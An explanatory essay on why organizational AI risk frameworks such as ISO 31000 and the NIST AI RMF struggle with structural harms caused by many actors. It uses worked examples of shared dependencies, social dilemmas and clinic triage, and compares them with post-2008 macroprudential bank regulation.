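# Limits of organizational risk management for structural and societal AI harms

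## Why harms from many actors differ from risks an organization owns

Organizational risk management is the coordinated work one organization does to direct and control itself with regard to risk. Companies, hospitals and public agencies commonly record the results in a risk register, which lists what could go wrong, how likely and how bad each risk is, and who is in charge of it. The best-known general standard is ISO 31000, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). For artificial intelligence, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023.

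Both documents start from the single organization, which works well for many AI problems. A bank whose credit model misjudges applicants can find the fault, fix it and take responsibility for it. This approach works less well when many organizations cause a harm together. If thousands of employers each replace a few clerks with software, or most lenders in a country rely on one supplier's model, each organization may manage its own risks competently while the country ends up with a problem that none of them has identified as a risk. Bank regulators faced a similar problem in the financial crisis of 2007–2009, and much of the thinking about it comes from finance.

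### Risks, owners and everyone else

The size of a risk combines the likelihood of an event with its consequences, as in NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of its AI framework. The simplest version multiplies the two, so a 1% chance of losing $1 million and a 10% chance of losing $100,000 are equally large risks, each with an expected loss of $10,000. ISO defines risk more loosely, as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, but its "level of risk" also combines consequences with likelihood (*Risk Management*, 2022, the Bureau of Indian Standards' identical national edition of ISO's vocabulary).

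A risk owner is the person or body that is accountable for a risk and has the authority to manage it. Accountability obliges the owner to act, and without authority they would take the blame for a risk they can't control. For a leaking pipe in a factory, the plant manager usually has both. When many organizations produce a harm together, often nobody has both.

Harms from many actors differ from risks an organization owns partly because of externalities, which are costs or benefits of an action that fall on people other than the one who decides on it. *Social Dilemmas* (Dawes, 1980) quotes a definition by the economist James Buchanan, which adds that these people have not explicitly agreed to the effect. ISO's vocabulary acknowledges in a note that one party's opportunity may be another party's threat. But an organization weighs risks against criteria based on its own objectives and circumstances,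 so it considers threats to others only as far as it chooses to or the law requires.

A structural harm arises from the combined behaviour of many actors, or from the setting they act in, and need not involve a fault by any one of them. A single factory that poisons a river creates an externality, but not a structural harm. A societal harm is a harm to a society, its institutions or its economy, whether one actor or many cause it. "Structural" therefore describes where a harm comes from and "societal" describes what it damages, so a harm can be one without being the other. A single company can do societal harm if its system manipulates voters on a large scale. A job-seeker whom every employer in town turns down because they all use the same screening software suffers a structural harm, though it may have no noticeable effect on the wider society.

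The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, explains societal harm with the case of a biased facial recognition system. A person whom the system wrongly singles out suffers an individual harm. The collective harm is the sum of such harms to all the people of colour who pass in front of the cameras. Everybody, including people the system never scans, has an interest in living in a society that treats its members equally, and the societal harm is the damage to that interest. But Smuha defines harm as a *wrongful* setback to an interest, which makes sense for a lawyer seeking a remedy but fits badly where nobody has done wrong. *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), by Kommerskollegium, Sweden's National Board of Trade, examines such cases, in which effects build up from many individually lawful design decisions and are hard to attribute to a single actor or violation.

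### Accidents, misuse and structure

The idea of structural risk entered AI policy largely through a short essay, *Thinking About Risks From AI*, in which Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected to the habit of dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse is when a person uses AI unethically, for instance by faking a voice to defraud someone. An accident is when a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, and in both there is an obvious person whose behaviour could change, the malicious user or the careless engineer. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural perspective starts from the idea that in many situations changing one agent's behaviour would barely change the risk. They compare such situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set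 the snow moving.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilization, and on one reading, which historians still dispute, this helped cause and widen the war. The trains ran as their builders intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe list AI counterparts including monopolies, displacement of workers and erosion of privacy, all of which can happen without an accident or obvious misuse.

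What looks like a plain accident can also have structural causes. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off emergency braking because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad compared with competitors' cars. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

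The Uber case also shows how blurry the category of structural risk is. A later commentary, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, acknowledges that structural risks overlap with accidents and misuse, and that a category of risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries. The distinction is more useful for asking whether a change by one actor would have prevented a particular harm. For the Uber crash, the answer is largely yes. The company could have left emergency braking enabled whatever pressure it faced, and its ordinary risk management should have required it.

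*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper with Dafoe among its authors, adopts nearly this test. It counts a harm as structural if the harm comes from interactions among people, organizations or AI systems and could not have been prevented by changing only one person's conduct, one AI system's aims or the safeguards around that system. The paper leaves structural risks out of its scope because they are much harder for a developer to address and often call for new norms or institutions. Schuett's earlier *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) instead lists accident, misuse and structural risks together as things that organizations developing and deploying AI need to manage. A company can manage its own contribution to a structural risk, but doing so may make little difference to the total. The DeepMind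 position therefore seems more realistic, although it is also convenient for a developer.

The term "systemic risk" has several meanings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sorts risks into misuse, malfunctions and "systemic risks" that arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy, which include much of what Zwetsloot and Dafoe call structural. Finance uses the term more narrowly. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, cite a standard definition of it as the risk of a breakdown in an entire system rather than in its parts. The EU's AI Act uses the term for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models.

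### Ten firms and one component

A small calculation shows how a danger to the whole can be missing from accurate records of every part. Suppose that ten firms each run a service with a 1% chance of failing in a given year. Each firm enters 1% in its register. If the failures are independent, so that trouble at one firm has no bearing on trouble at another, the probability that all ten fail in the same year is

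0.01^10 = 10^-20,

which for practical purposes is never. Now suppose instead that all ten services run on one shared component, which fails in 1% of years and takes every service down with it. The probability that all ten fail together is 1%. Every register still has 1% in it, and every register is correct.

Pooling the registers would not help. The ten entries add up to an expected 0.1 failures a year whether the firms fail independently or share a component. Counting the years with at least one failure would mislead, because they make up about 9.6% of years when failures are independent (1 − 0.99^10) but only 1% with the shared component. The more dangerous arrangement would therefore look safer. The registers omit the joint probability, the chance that the failures coincide. Working it out requires knowing what each firm depends on, as well as the individual probabilities.

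A shared component greatly raises the probability of joint failure even when it accounts for only a small part of each firm's risk. If the component fails in only 0.1% of years and the rest of each firm's 1% risk arises independently, the probability that all ten fail together is still about 0.1%, which is 10^17 times the figure for full independence.

A single firm might reasonably not worry about failing at the same time as its rivals, since its own outage costs it about as much whether or not they are down too. But shoppers who can switch when one payment company stops working cannot pay if all ten do. The extra harm from failing together falls mostly on people outside the firms, so similarity between firms is a source of externalities. *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system*, a column on the economics site VoxEU, argues that a financial institution that becomes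 more like the others makes joint failures more likely and does not take this into account.

Worse, sensible risk management can create the problem. Suppose each of the ten firms began with its own component, which failed independently in 2% of years. The probability of all ten failing together was then about 10^-17. Moving to the shared component halves the risk in each firm's register but raises the probability of joint failure to 1%. A competent risk manager looking only at their own firm would recommend the move. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, by Nicholas Beale, David Rand, Martin Nowak and colleagues, studies this tension among banks. A bank that diversifies its holdings lowers its own chance of failure, but many banks may diversify in similar ways. As the Harvard Gazette reported in *A plan for better banking* (2011), making individual banks safer may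 therefore make the financial system more dangerous.

Microprudential regulation aims to keep individual financial institutions sound, while macroprudential regulation aims to keep the financial system stable by acting on common exposures, connections and cycles. The economist Claudio Borio describes the ultimate goal of macroprudential regulation as avoiding or containing the costs of system-wide distress for the real economy.

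### A hundred firms and a tool that pays

Better information would help considerably with the shared component. In other cases, the harm happens even though everyone has all the information.

Suppose that 100 firms can each adopt a tool. Adoption brings the adopter a gain of 10, and each adoption costs every firm, the adopter included, 0.2. Perhaps each new user wears away a little of the public's trust in the whole industry. Whatever the others do, a firm that adopts gains 10 and adds only 0.2 to its own costs, so it comes out 9.8 ahead. All 100 adopt. Each firm then bears the cost of 100 adoptions and ends at

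10 − (100 × 0.2) = 10 − 20 = −10.

If no firm had adopted, each would have ended at 0. But a firm that abstains while the others adopt loses 10 and saves 0.2, so its result falls from −10 to −19.8.

The first adopter gains a net 9.8, but its adoption costs the other 99 firms a total of 19.8, so the industry as a whole is already worse off. Adopters will not notice this in their own accounts for some time, because each is still better off than before anyone had the tool as long as fewer than 50 firms have it.

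Dawes calls this kind of situation a social dilemma. Each individual does better by defecting, whatever the others do, yet all of them do better if all cooperate than if all defect. In one game Dawes describes, three players each hold up a red or a blue poker chip. A player who holds up red receives $3, but all three players pay a $1 fine for each red chip. A player who holds up blue receives $1, and nobody is fined for it. If all three choose blue, each ends up with $1, and if all three choose red, each ends up with nothing. But whatever the others do, a player gains $1 by switching from blue to red, because the switch brings in $2 more and adds only $1 to that player's fines.

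Payoffs alone do not determine whether people cooperate. Dawes and two colleagues ran an experiment with groups of eight playing for real money, and found 72% cooperation in groups that could talk and 31% in groups that could not. But eight people who will have to face one another afterwards are more likely to cooperate than 100 competing companies. The more usual remedy is for an authority to change the payoffs. In the example, a charge above 9.8 per adoption would remove each firm's incentive to adopt. Dawes warns that enforcement can cost more than the cooperation is worth. If all 100 firms cooperate, each ends at 0 instead of −10, so together they should be willing to pay up to 1,000 for enforcement.

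This assumes that the firms bear the costs themselves. If the costs fell on workers or tenants instead, each firm would keep its full 10 and the firms would face no dilemma. The industry would be 1,000 better off and other people 2,000 worse off. The firms would then have reason to fight a rule that binds them all, which they would have reason to support if they bore the costs themselves.

### Who sees, who bears, who can act

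When many actors produce a harm, it helps to ask separately who can see it, who bears it, and who has both the power and the motive to act.

None of the ten firms can see the danger in the shared component from its own records. The supplier can, because it knows its customers, and so could an authority that collected the names of every firm's suppliers. In other cases, the supplier may not see the danger either because, as NIST notes, organizations developing an AI system often lack information about how others may use it. The people harmed frequently know least. Smuha describes a knowledge gap in which people may not realize that an AI system has harmed them, let alone be able to prove it, and societal harm in particular tends to become apparent only over the longer term.

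People who know they have been harmed may still have little reason to complain, because each person's loss is too small to justify the cost of challenging it. Smuha calls this the threshold problem. A firm in the 100-firm example loses 20 in total, but it loses only 0.2 to each of 100 different sources, and no single loss is large enough to justify paying a lawyer.

The actor with the power to prevent a harm may not be the one with a motive to do so. The supplier of the shared component can make it more reliable and has some motive to, but it has hardly any motive to send half its customers to a rival for the sake of variety. On the test that Shah and colleagues use, the shared component is a borderline structural case, because one supplier with a better product could prevent the harm. None of the ten firms could, since a firm that switched suppliers would protect its own customers but the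 other nine would still fail together. In the 100-firm example, every firm has a motive to want the tool banned for all, but no firm has the power to ban it.

Smuha connects this with what philosophers call the problem of many hands, in which so many contribute to an outcome that responsibility for it is hard to place. Smuha finds the problem among the components of an AI system, among the people inside an organization, and among the organizations in a network. An organization can use a risk register to assign an owner to a component or a department, but a network of separate firms has no common management to assign one.

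## What ISO 31000 and the NIST AI framework ask of an organization

The 2018 edition of ISO 31000 applies to any kind of risk in any kind of organization. It contains guidelines rather than requirements, so auditors do not certify companies against it. NIST's AI framework deals only with AI and is also voluntary. Both cover harm to people outside the organization, but at several steps they let the organization decide how much that harm counts.

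### The ISO 31000 process

Suppose a group of twelve medical clinics wants to buy a widely used AI model to sort patients' messages by urgency. Under ISO 31000, the group begins by defining the scope of the exercise, the context it works in, and its risk criteria, which set how much and what type of risk it will take in pursuit of its objectives. If those objectives are to answer patients quickly and stay within budget, a long wait for one of its own patients will count for a lot, but crowding at the city's emergency departments will count only if the group chooses to include it.

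The next step is risk identification, in which an organization should list risks whether or not it controls their sources. The clinics should therefore list a fault in the supplier's model even though they cannot repair it.

In the analysis, the group works out how likely each event is, what its consequences would be and how well existing safeguards work. Suppose it receives 100,000 messages a year, of which 1,000 are urgent, and a trial suggests that the model will rank 3% of the urgent ones, or 30 a year, as routine. If nurses reading the routine queue catch nine in ten of these the same day, three patients a year will wait too long. ISO 31000 also lists complexity and connectivity among the factors to consider. A careful analyst could take that as a reason to think about other users of the same model, though the standard offers no method for doing so.

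Evaluation compares the result with the criteria. If the group had decided to tolerate five such delays a year, it can carry on and still follow the standard. If it had set the limit at one, it has to act or, as ISO also allows, reconsider its objectives.

An organization that decides to act then chooses a treatment. It can drop the project, remove the source of the risk, make the event less likely or less harmful, share the risk through a contract or an insurance policy, or knowingly keep it. ISO also includes taking on more risk to pursue an opportunity. An organization can take each of these steps alone or with a business partner. The clinics could buy a different model, but they can't stop every other clinic in the city from buying this one.

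Consultation, record-keeping and monitoring continue throughout the process. ISO counts as a stakeholder anyone who may be affected by a decision or believes they may be, so a nearby hospital could join the discussion and complain about crowding. The group's response depends largely on the criteria it set at the start, which it can revise but doesn't have to.

### ISO's standards for AI

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission have published several standards that build on this process for AI. ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) follows the same steps and adds typical sources of AI risk, such as opaque models and high levels of automation. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organization uses to run its AI work. Auditors can certify a company against this second standard.

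For harm to outsiders, the most important addition in ISO/IEC 42001 is the impact assessment. An organization has to assess how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and societies, and consider the results in its risk assessment. ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) gives guidance on the impact assessment, including when to repeat it and how to deal with foreseeable misuse.

An impact assessment begins with the people affected, whereas an ordinary ISO 31000 assessment begins with the organization's objectives. The clinics would have to consider patients who describe their symptoms badly or write in a second language, even if those patients rarely complain and never sue. This is an improvement, but each assessment still covers only one organization's systems. A hundred clinic groups could each assess the same model thoroughly and correctly find that their own use of it has a minor effect on the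 health service, even if their combined effect is large.

### NIST's four functions

*AI RMF Core* (2023), the practical part of NIST's framework, lists 72 outcomes for an organization to aim for, grouped into four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Organizations may choose the outcomes that suit their needs and resources and work on them in almost any order.

The Govern function concerns the organization itself. Executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, staff know their roles, and the organization keeps an inventory of its AI systems and a plan for failures in suppliers' systems. In the Map function, the organization describes a particular AI system's purpose, its setting, and its possible effects on individuals, communities and society. It should then know enough to make an initial decision about whether to go ahead.

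The Measure function consists mostly of testing. The organization checks the system for reliability, security, bias, privacy and other qualities before launch and regularly afterwards, and documents any risks it cannot measure. Under Manage, it decides whether to proceed, ranks the risks by impact, likelihood and the resources available, and responds to the important ones. NIST mentions mitigating, transferring, avoiding and accepting a risk, which is roughly a shorter version of ISO's list of responses.

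The organization's objectives appear under Map, where it documents its mission and the business value it expects. Its risk tolerance appears under Govern, Map and Measure. Tolerance helps determine how much risk management the organization does and, later, whether it considers a tested system safe enough to use. Under one outcome, the organization also consults outside experts and affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so an organization with a high tolerance could consult fewer of the people who might tell it that its tolerance is too high.

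### The case for the standards, and where NIST limits its own

Under the NIST framework, an organization should consider harm to individuals, communities, society, the environment and the planet, not just its own legal risk. Where an AI system presents unacceptable risks, such as severe harm that is already happening or catastrophic risks, "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until the organization can manage them. The organization should also collect feedback about the system's effects on society from people outside the team that built or deployed it, give affected communities a way to report problems, and tell them about incidents.

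If suppliers and buyers all applied the standards conscientiously, some harms from many actors would shrink. For example, a supplier that gathered reports from all its customers would notice a fault that each customer had seen only once or twice. Organizations can also start before legislators understand the technology, and can adapt the framework to settings its drafters never thought of. The standards therefore do some good even for structural harms, and they may provide most of what is needed for harms that one organization can prevent.

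The NIST framework does not prescribe a risk tolerance, which it defines as an organization's readiness to bear risk in order to achieve its objectives. That definition works well for a company risking its own money, but when patients bear the harm, the clinics are deciding how much risk other people will take. NIST adds that laws, industry norms and communities can influence tolerance, but where no guidelines exist, the organization should define a reasonable level itself. The rule about stopping therefore depends heavily on the judgment of the organization that would have to stop, although NIST's examples limit its discretion.

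NIST also acknowledges that effective risk management needs accountability, a suitable culture and incentives, and that using the framework alone will not provide them. In the earlier example of 100 firms and a profitable tool, every firm could follow the framework and still gain by adopting the tool. A firm might stop using the tool out of conscience, but the framework does not assure it that its competitors will stop too.

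These limits come partly from NIST's mandate. According to NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), Congress directed it to produce a resource for organizations that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems, and NIST intended it to be voluntary and to fit every sector. A single risk tolerance for toy makers and nuclear plants would make little sense. But somebody still has to set a tolerance when a risk falls on people other than those who take it.

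### One row in a risk register

The clinics' purchase shows what this means in practice. Suppose the supplier releases a new version of the model that marks too many routine messages as urgent, and the clinics send those patients to the city's emergency departments. With 100,000 messages a year and about 250 working days, the group handles 400 messages a day. If the faulty version wrongly marks 5% of them as urgent, 20 patients a day make a needless trip to hospital. A well-run clinic group might fill in its register like this:

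| Cell | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | New version of the model marks routine messages as urgent |
| Source | Supplier's updates |
| Likelihood | 10% per update (2 of the last 20 versions); supplier's own test results unknown |
| Consequences for the group | Complaints and staff time, about $2,000 a day |
| Consequences for its patients | About 20 needless hospital visits a day |
| Consequences for everyone else | **Cannot complete** |
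| Existing controls | Weekly check of a sample of urgent messages |
| Risk owner | Medical director, for the clinics' use of the model; **cannot complete** for its use across the city |
| Treatment | Try each version on 500 old messages; return to nurses if it fails |
| Risk after treatment | 2% per update for the group; **cannot complete** for everyone else |

The likelihood estimate is unreliable because it rests on the organization's own experience. NIST notes this difficulty, since a developer may not be open about how it measures risk or may use measures that don't match the buyer's. A better contract could largely solve this.

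The consequences for everyone else are harder to estimate. Say the city's emergency departments can take 50 extra patients a day. If only this group uses the faulty version, the departments can absorb its 20 patients with little harm to others. If ten groups of the same size use it, 200 extra patients arrive and somebody with a heart attack waits behind them. The group cannot tell which outcome to enter without knowing who else uses the model, and in which version. It could find out with a few phone calls in a small town, but probably not in a large city, because competitors have little reason to tell one another what software they use. The supplier knows its customers but not how much room the hospitals have, and the hospitals see the extra patients but don't know why they came.

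Even if the group knew the answer, it could do little to change the outcome. It could have a nurse check every urgent message before sending anyone to hospital, which would spare its own patients but only reduce the total from 200 to 180. Insurance would protect the group's finances but leave the emergency departments just as crowded. The fallback plan of switching off the model and hiring temporary nurses would work if only one group used it, but if every group has the same plan, ten may call the same agency on the same morning.

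The remaining requirement is an owner. The medical director has authority over the clinics and is accountable for them, but nobody in the group has authority over what happens across the city. NIST is still working out how to divide responsibility even along a single supply chain. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin on a workshop with more than 400 participants, lists clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users as future work. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", NIST's current term for AI in general.

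### What NIST heard while drafting

In September 2021, before NIST had a draft of its AI framework, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that an organization's AI designers might regard grave risks to society as very unlikely or outside the organization's direct responsibility. They asked for guidance on identifying such risks and saw substantial challenges in addressing them through a voluntary framework. They suggested reminding companies that an association with social harm could damage their reputation. They also recommended consulting a wide range of outsiders, looking beyond a system's intended uses, avoiding some systems and protecting whistleblowers.

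In *Comments on the Initial Draft of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, Schuett and Anderljung (2022) of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in Oxford, objected that the draft paid too little attention to catastrophic and systemic risks. Their main example of a systemic risk was the foundation model, a large model that other companies adapt for many products. A weakness in one such model, such as poor cybersecurity, could spread to many of those products. The draft did mention "harm to a system", with the financial system as an example, but they worried that organizations would take this to mean harm to the AI system itself. They wanted NIST to add systemic risks from foundation models as an example.

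Schuett and Anderljung also acknowledged that they did not know how large the existing systemic risks from AI were, or what role risk management should play in reducing them. An extra example in a list would have made the problem more visible to companies, but the clinics still would not have known how to fill in the empty cells.

The final text matches some of this advice. It includes outcomes on outside feedback, covers uses beyond the intended ones, and lists catastrophic risks among the reasons to stop development. NIST also mentions that AI risks can be "systemic or localized". Many other people commented on the drafts, so these matches don't show whose advice NIST followed.

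Other suggestions had less influence on the final framework. None of its 72 outcomes deals with whistleblowers. GovAI had proposed an internal audit function because companies might otherwise implement the framework superficially. The final version instead calls for regular reviews that involve internal experts who did not build the system, or independent assessors. Its guidance on foundation models is that an organization should monitor the pre-trained models it uses as part of maintaining its own systems. This is sensible advice for the clinics, but following it would not show them how many other clinics depend on the same model.

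### A critique from safety research

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) develops GovAI's worry about box-ticking further, drawing lessons for AI from industrial disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. (AUC, the "area under the curve", is a common score for how well a model performs.) One lesson is that safe components do not guarantee a safe system. The paper cites a faulty update to popular security software that shut down computers around the world and disrupted transport networks and financial markets.

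Kroll and colleagues object that NIST's framework is so flexible that it leaves a lot to interpretation. Companies, government and policymakers have quickly made it their focal point, but any organization applying it must first work out what it means for its own systems. Looking for risks can then become an empty ritual, in which people fill in the forms and come away believing the risks are under control. Kroll and colleagues think the technical standards now in preparation have the opposite fault, because most of them deal with the behaviour or reliability of single components. They accept that ISO/IEC 42001 covers management of the whole system, but think that how to make it work in practice is still an open question.

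Kroll and colleagues also give an example of organizational risk management that works. Large internet companies often set an "error budget", a risk tolerance stated as the amount of downtime they will accept over a period. If a service exceeds it, new features have to wait. Executives can overrule the engineers, but the companies deliberately make this hard to do. Kroll and colleagues credit the success of error budgets mainly to a political effort within the industry, which got executives to commit in advance to valuing a long-term reputation for reliability over short-term pressure to release products. They conclude that where safety conflicts with a company's long-term interests as well as its short-term ones, the constraint has to come from outside, for instance from regulation.

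The argument rests mainly on comparisons with other industries. The paper doesn't count how many users of NIST's framework follow it only as a ritual, and it notes how little research there is on whether practices such as documentation make AI safer. The danger is therefore plausible, but its extent is unknown. Most of the remedies, such as giving critics real influence and recording who decided what and why, would also work inside one organization. They would help the clinics notice a faulty update sooner, but they would not help much with the 180 patients whom other clinics send to hospital.

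### The revision, and a new draft on company-wide risk

In its AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, the White House told NIST to revise the framework and remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In mid-2026 the framework's home page, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, still described version 1.0 as under revision, and NIST appears not to have released a revised draft by early December. It has added to the framework in the meantime, releasing a concept note in April 2026 for a profile (a version of the guidance for a particular use) aimed at operators of critical infrastructure.

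NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a general topic page last modified on September 30, 2026, has the new label in its title but lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. Anyone following the revision should therefore search for both names.

The ordered deletions would clearly affect one group of outcomes under Govern, the group on workforce diversity and inclusion. Deleting references to misinformation would remove a familiar example of societal harm. But none of the three changes concerns risk tolerance or incentives, so the revised framework could well resemble the current one on these points.

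A separate NIST draft deals more directly with how organizations count harm to others. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (SP 800-221r1; Witte, 2026) describes how risk registers for information technology can feed into an enterprise-wide risk profile. It covers AI along with cybersecurity, privacy and supply chains. According to NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), the approach lets organizations express risks in "financial, mission, and reputational terms" so that executives can compare them with other business risks and divide resources sensibly. NIST published the draft on October 22, 2026, and is accepting comments until December 7.

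This is useful for an executive with one budget, but harm to outsiders reaches the top only if it affects one of the organization's own concerns. The organization's mission can cover much of that harm. A public hospital or a government agency exists to serve people, so harm to them is a failure of its mission even if it costs the organization nothing. A private clinic group might define its mission as caring for its own patients, and then the crowded emergency departments would count only if they affected the group's finances or reputation.

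The money at stake for the group is $2,000 a day, however many other groups use the model. The Berkeley researchers had hoped that concern for reputation would make companies consider society, and it may well do so when a company causes harm alone. If this group were the only one sending patients to hospital needlessly, the local newspaper would have an obvious culprit. If ten groups did it at once, most of the blame would probably go to the supplier and the rest would be divided among the groups, so each might lose less of its reputation even though the harm to the city would be greater.

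## How bank regulation turned to the whole system after 2008

Before 2008, bank regulators took an approach close to that of ISO 31000, but theirs had the force of law. Each bank measured its own risks and held capital against them, and supervisors checked the results. Capital, or equity, is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its shareholders, and it absorbs losses before depositors and lenders do. A bank with assets of 100 and debts of 96 has equity of 4.

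The banks at the centre of the crisis were heavily regulated in this way. In *The Fundamental Principles of Financial Regulation*, Brunnermeier, Crockett and colleagues (2009) trace the failure partly to an unstated assumption that if each bank is safe, the system is safe too. They wanted to keep the rules for individual banks and add rules for the whole system, which is broadly what happened.

### A fire sale, step by step

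Suppose a bank keeps its assets at 25 times its equity, a ratio known as leverage. It starts with assets of 100 and equity of 4. Its assets then lose 1% of their value. It still owes 96, so its equity drops to 3, and its assets are now 33 times its equity. To return to a ratio of 25, it has to cut its assets to 75, so it sells 24 and uses the money to repay debt.

One bank can do this without much effect on prices. But if all banks own similar assets and all of them sell, prices fall again. Say the sales push prices down by another 1%, after each bank has sold what it needed to:

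| Stage | Assets | Debt | Equity | Must sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 96 | 4 | 0 |
| First 1% loss | 99 | 96 | 3 | 24 |
| After the sale | 75 | 72 | 3 | 0 |
| Second 1% loss | 74.25 | 72 | 2.25 | 18 |
| After the second sale | 56.25 | 54 | 2.25 | 0 |

Prices have fallen by about 2%, but each bank has lost 44% of its equity and sold assets worth 42. The first loss came from outside, but the banks caused the second by being careful. A bank's risk register could include an accurate estimate of the first loss, but to estimate the second, the bank would need to know what all the other banks own and how much they have borrowed.

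Lenders can make the spiral worse by lending less against the same securities. A bank that borrows against a security usually gets slightly less than its market price, and the difference is called the "haircut". With a haircut of 2%, the bank needs $2 of its own money to hold $100 of securities, so its leverage can reach 50. If nervous lenders raise the haircut to 4%, the maximum drops to 25, and a bank at the limit has to double its equity or sell half its securities. Brunnermeier and colleagues point out that a similar increase does little harm when haircuts are already large. Raising the haircut from 20% to 21% reduces maximum leverage only from 5 to about 4.8.

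Forced sales can spread trouble even among firms that owe one another nothing. In the summer of 2002, falling share prices brought European life insurers close to their solvency limits. The insurers sold shares to reduce their risk, which lowered prices further and led to more sales. Regulators stopped the spiral by suspending the solvency tests for several weeks. The tests protected policyholders when a single insurer was in trouble, but they worsened the fall in prices when all the insurers were in trouble at once.

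Central banks had mostly studied a different kind of contagion, in which one bank defaults, its lender takes a loss and defaults too, and so on. Their simulations produced serious contagion only after implausibly large shocks. Brunnermeier and colleagues think this is because the simulated banks wait for the next default, whereas real banks sell assets and stop lending as soon as they see trouble coming.

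A shortage of cash can also build up without any bank taking much risk. In an example that Brunnermeier and colleagues take from the economist Martin Hellwig, the first bank in a chain accepts a deposit that the customer can withdraw at any time and lends the money to a second bank for one week. The second lends it to a third for two weeks, and so on. With 52 banks in the chain, the last one borrows for 51 weeks and lends to a business for 52. Each bank lends for only a week longer than it borrows, but together they have financed a one-year loan with a deposit that can be withdrawn at any time.

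These problems are worse in banking than in most industries. A carmaker's rivals gain customers when it fails, but when a bank fails, depositors start to worry about similar banks, other banks lose money they had lent it, and its borrowers have to find a new lender that knows nothing about them. The surviving banks may then cut lending, which weakens the economy and leads to more defaults.

### An old idea that needed a crisis

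Regulators had heard much of this well before 2008. Andrew Crockett, then head of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organization owned by central banks, made the case to an international conference of bank supervisors in September 2000. In *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability*, Crockett (2000) compared the macroprudential approach to judging a portfolio of securities by its overall performance.

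Crockett thought that trying to keep every bank sound was too ambitious, because occasional failures do little damage and preventing all of them would protect badly run banks from the market. He also thought it was not ambitious enough, because regulators who ignore the combined effect of banks' behaviour may miss the most important dangers. The IMF estimated that more than a dozen banking crises over the previous 15 years had each directly cost more than 10% of GDP.

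In the speech, Crockett also suggested thinking of risk as something that builds up in good times and materializes in recessions. Banks' measures of risk look best near the top of a boom, when asset prices are high and few borrowers default, although that is when the danger is greatest. Banks should therefore strengthen their defences during booms. Regulators should also hold a bank to a higher standard if its failure would do more damage.

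These two recommendations match Borio's two dimensions of macroprudential policy, which concern how risk in the system changes over time and how it is spread across institutions at any given moment. Both were difficult to measure. The BIS speech *Making macroprudential concerns operational* (2004) described the available indicators as, in effect, the sum of data about individual firms. They contained little information about how the risks were distributed or how firms might react to one another, much like the pooled risk registers in the earlier example of ten firms.

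In a follow-up speech also titled *Marrying the micro- and macroprudential dimensions of financial stability*, Knight (2006) found that supervisors had adopted more of this perspective, but that analytical, institutional and political obstacles remained. The crisis began the next year, so a good diagnosis was evidently not enough to make regulators restrain a profitable boom.

### Capital that rises in a boom

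The main international response was Basel III, a set of standards that the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision agreed on in 2010 and completed in 2017. The committee consists of central banks and supervisors, and its standards take effect only when countries write them into their own rules. Basel III raised minimum common equity, the most reliable kind of capital, from 2% to 4.5% of risk-weighted assets and added a permanent buffer of 2.5%. Risk weights reflect how risky each asset is, so $100 of loans with a 50% weight counts as $50.

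The countercyclical capital buffer comes on top of this and follows Crockett's advice about booms. To set it, a national authority first divides total credit to households and businesses by GDP, then compares the ratio with its long-run trend. If credit is 156% of GDP and the trend is 150%, the "credit-to-GDP gap" is 6 percentage points. The Basel guide suggests no buffer up to a gap of 2 points and a buffer of 2.5% at a gap of 10 or more. In between it rises in a straight line:

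buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8.

A gap of 6 therefore gives a buffer of 1.25%. A bank with risk-weighted assets of 400, all in that country, would need 5 more in equity. If half its risk-weighted lending were in a country with no buffer, it would need 2.5 more.

Banks usually have up to a year to build the buffer, but an authority can release it immediately. A bank that draws on its buffer can stay open, though it faces limits on dividends and bonuses. The fire-sale example shows why release is important. Suppose regulators had required leverage of no more than 20 during the boom, so that the bank held equity of 5 against assets of 100. After losing 1, it has equity of 4 and assets of 99. If the regulators still insist on leverage of 20, the bank has to sell 19 of its assets, but if they allow 25 again, it doesn't have to sell any.

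Brunnermeier and colleagues wanted a rule that left regulators as little discretion as possible. They expected supervisors with more discretion to hesitate in a boom, when borrowers, lenders and politicians are all happy. The Basel version, however, lets authorities depart from the guide. They sometimes have good reason to, because a long boom raises the trend, which can keep the gap negative for years after the crash. The Bank of England raised its buffer to 1% in 2018 even though the UK's gap was well below zero.

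### Banks whose failure would spread

A systemically important institution is one whose failure would threaten the wider system, so it faces stricter rules. The Basel Committee scores the largest international banks on 13 indicators in five equally weighted categories: their size, their connections with other financial firms, how hard their services would be to replace, the complexity of their business, and their cross-border activity.

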